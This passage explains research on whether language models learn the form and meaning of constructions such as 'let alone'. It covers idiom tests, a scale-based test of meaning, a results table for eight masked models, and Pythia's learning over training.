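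Seven of the eight models had an AUC below 50% for idioms, which means they predicted literal uses more easily. These models probably hadn't learned the idioms, so the words in figurative uses were harder to predict from context. The lowest AUC was 34.4%, so reversing that model's answers would give 65.6%, not far below RoBERTa.

Models that did better on these tests also did better on the BabyLM benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.78. A generally better model would do well on both, so the correlation doesn't show that learning constructions improves the other abilities. The models resemble children only in how much text they receive, and some learned partly from text that other language models wrote.

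### Knowing "let alone" without knowing what it means

Global affinity can show that a model expects the words of a construction, but a construction also has a meaning. "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" implies that the second item is further along a scale, here that the huge rock is harder to lift. "Much less", "never mind" and "not to mention" can work the same way.

In *Unpacking Let Alone*, Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained models on 100 million words, in which "let alone" appeared fewer than 300 times. The models were correct in 88% to 99% of tests of three restrictions on the construction's form, such as the one that rules out "I could lift the orange crate let alone the green crate".

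The models scored 4.9% on meaning, where guessing would give 25%. In one example, the model is given a sentence saying that someone couldn't afford the red sunglasses, let alone the black ones, and must then prefer a sentence saying that the black ones cost more. GPT-4.1 scored 94% when asked such questions directly. An answer counted only if the model was right with the colours in both orders, so a fixed preference for one colour could push the score towards zero.

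Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, thought the colours might have made the test too artificial. They used real scales instead, such as small to large, and tested 36 models of different sizes. For the masked models, the test works like this:

1. Start with "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one. Lifting a tiny rock is ___ than lifting a huge one."
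2. Record how strongly the model prefers "easier" to "harder" in the gap.
3. Replace "let alone" with "or" and record the preference again.

The model is correct if "let alone" increases its preference for "easier":

ln( p(easier) / p(harder) ) with "let alone" > ln( p(easier) / p(harder) ) with "or"

The comparison with "or" is necessary because any model that encodes facts about rocks should give "easier" the higher probability in both versions. This test of meaning also measures a prediction shift, because it keeps the gap the same and replaces another part of the text.

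The table gives the 2026 study's results for "let alone" in eight masked models. Ettin is a recent family of models of several sizes, all trained on the same data. Guessing would score 50% on meaning.

| Model | Parameters | Global affinity | Form | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ettin | 68 million | 0.998 | 88.3% | 29.3% |
| BERT base | 110 million | 0.999 | 89.8% | 48.9% |
| RoBERTa base | 125 million | 0.998 | 93.3% | 51.5% |
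| Ettin | 150 million | 0.995 | 93.2% | 81.3% |
| BERT large | 335 million | 0.999 | 59.4% | 41.0% |
| RoBERTa large | 355 million | 0.996 | 82.8% | 71.7% |
| Ettin | 400 million | 0.990 | 82.5% | 92.0% |
| Ettin | 1 billion | 0.995 | 89.2% | 65.6% |

Global affinity is almost 1 in every model and does not show which models understand the construction. The two BERT models have the highest values but score below 50% on meaning, while the model that scores best on meaning has the lowest global affinity. The pattern is similar for "much less", with a global affinity of at least 0.98 in all 12 masked models tested. Global affinity varies more for the other two phrases. For "never mind", it ranges from 0.42 to 0.96, perhaps because the phrase has other common uses.

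High values for "let alone" are expected because the test masks one word at a time, and few words other than "alone" could follow a visible "let" after a negative statement. Here too, masking both words together would be more informative, since the model would have to infer the construction from the rest of the sentence.

Some scores on the meaning test are too far below chance to come from guessing. In the smallest Ettin model, "let alone" moved the preference in the wrong direction about 70% of the time, so the model's predictions evidently respond to the construction, but not in the way its meaning requires. A measure of the shift's size, such as local affinity, would count this as an effect, but the meaning test also checks the shift's direction.

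Scivetti and colleagues found that models with fewer than about 400 million parameters mostly did no better than chance on meaning. But the Ettin model with 150 million parameters beat the one with a billion, so size doesn't explain everything. World knowledge may also help models with sentences about rocks. To separate its effect from that of the construction, the 2026 study also used implausible sentences such as "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one", which implies that the tiny rock is harder to lift. The Ettin model with 400 million parameters learned to follow the construction in these sentences much later in training than in the plausible ones.

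Pythia, a 12-billion-parameter model that predicts the next word, did best overall, averaging 96.5% on meaning across the four phrases. Copies saved throughout its training show that it learned the form of these constructions long before their meaning. Its progress on meaning was essentially unrelated to its progress on form, but correlated moderately (0.48) with its progress on questions about physical relations between objects.
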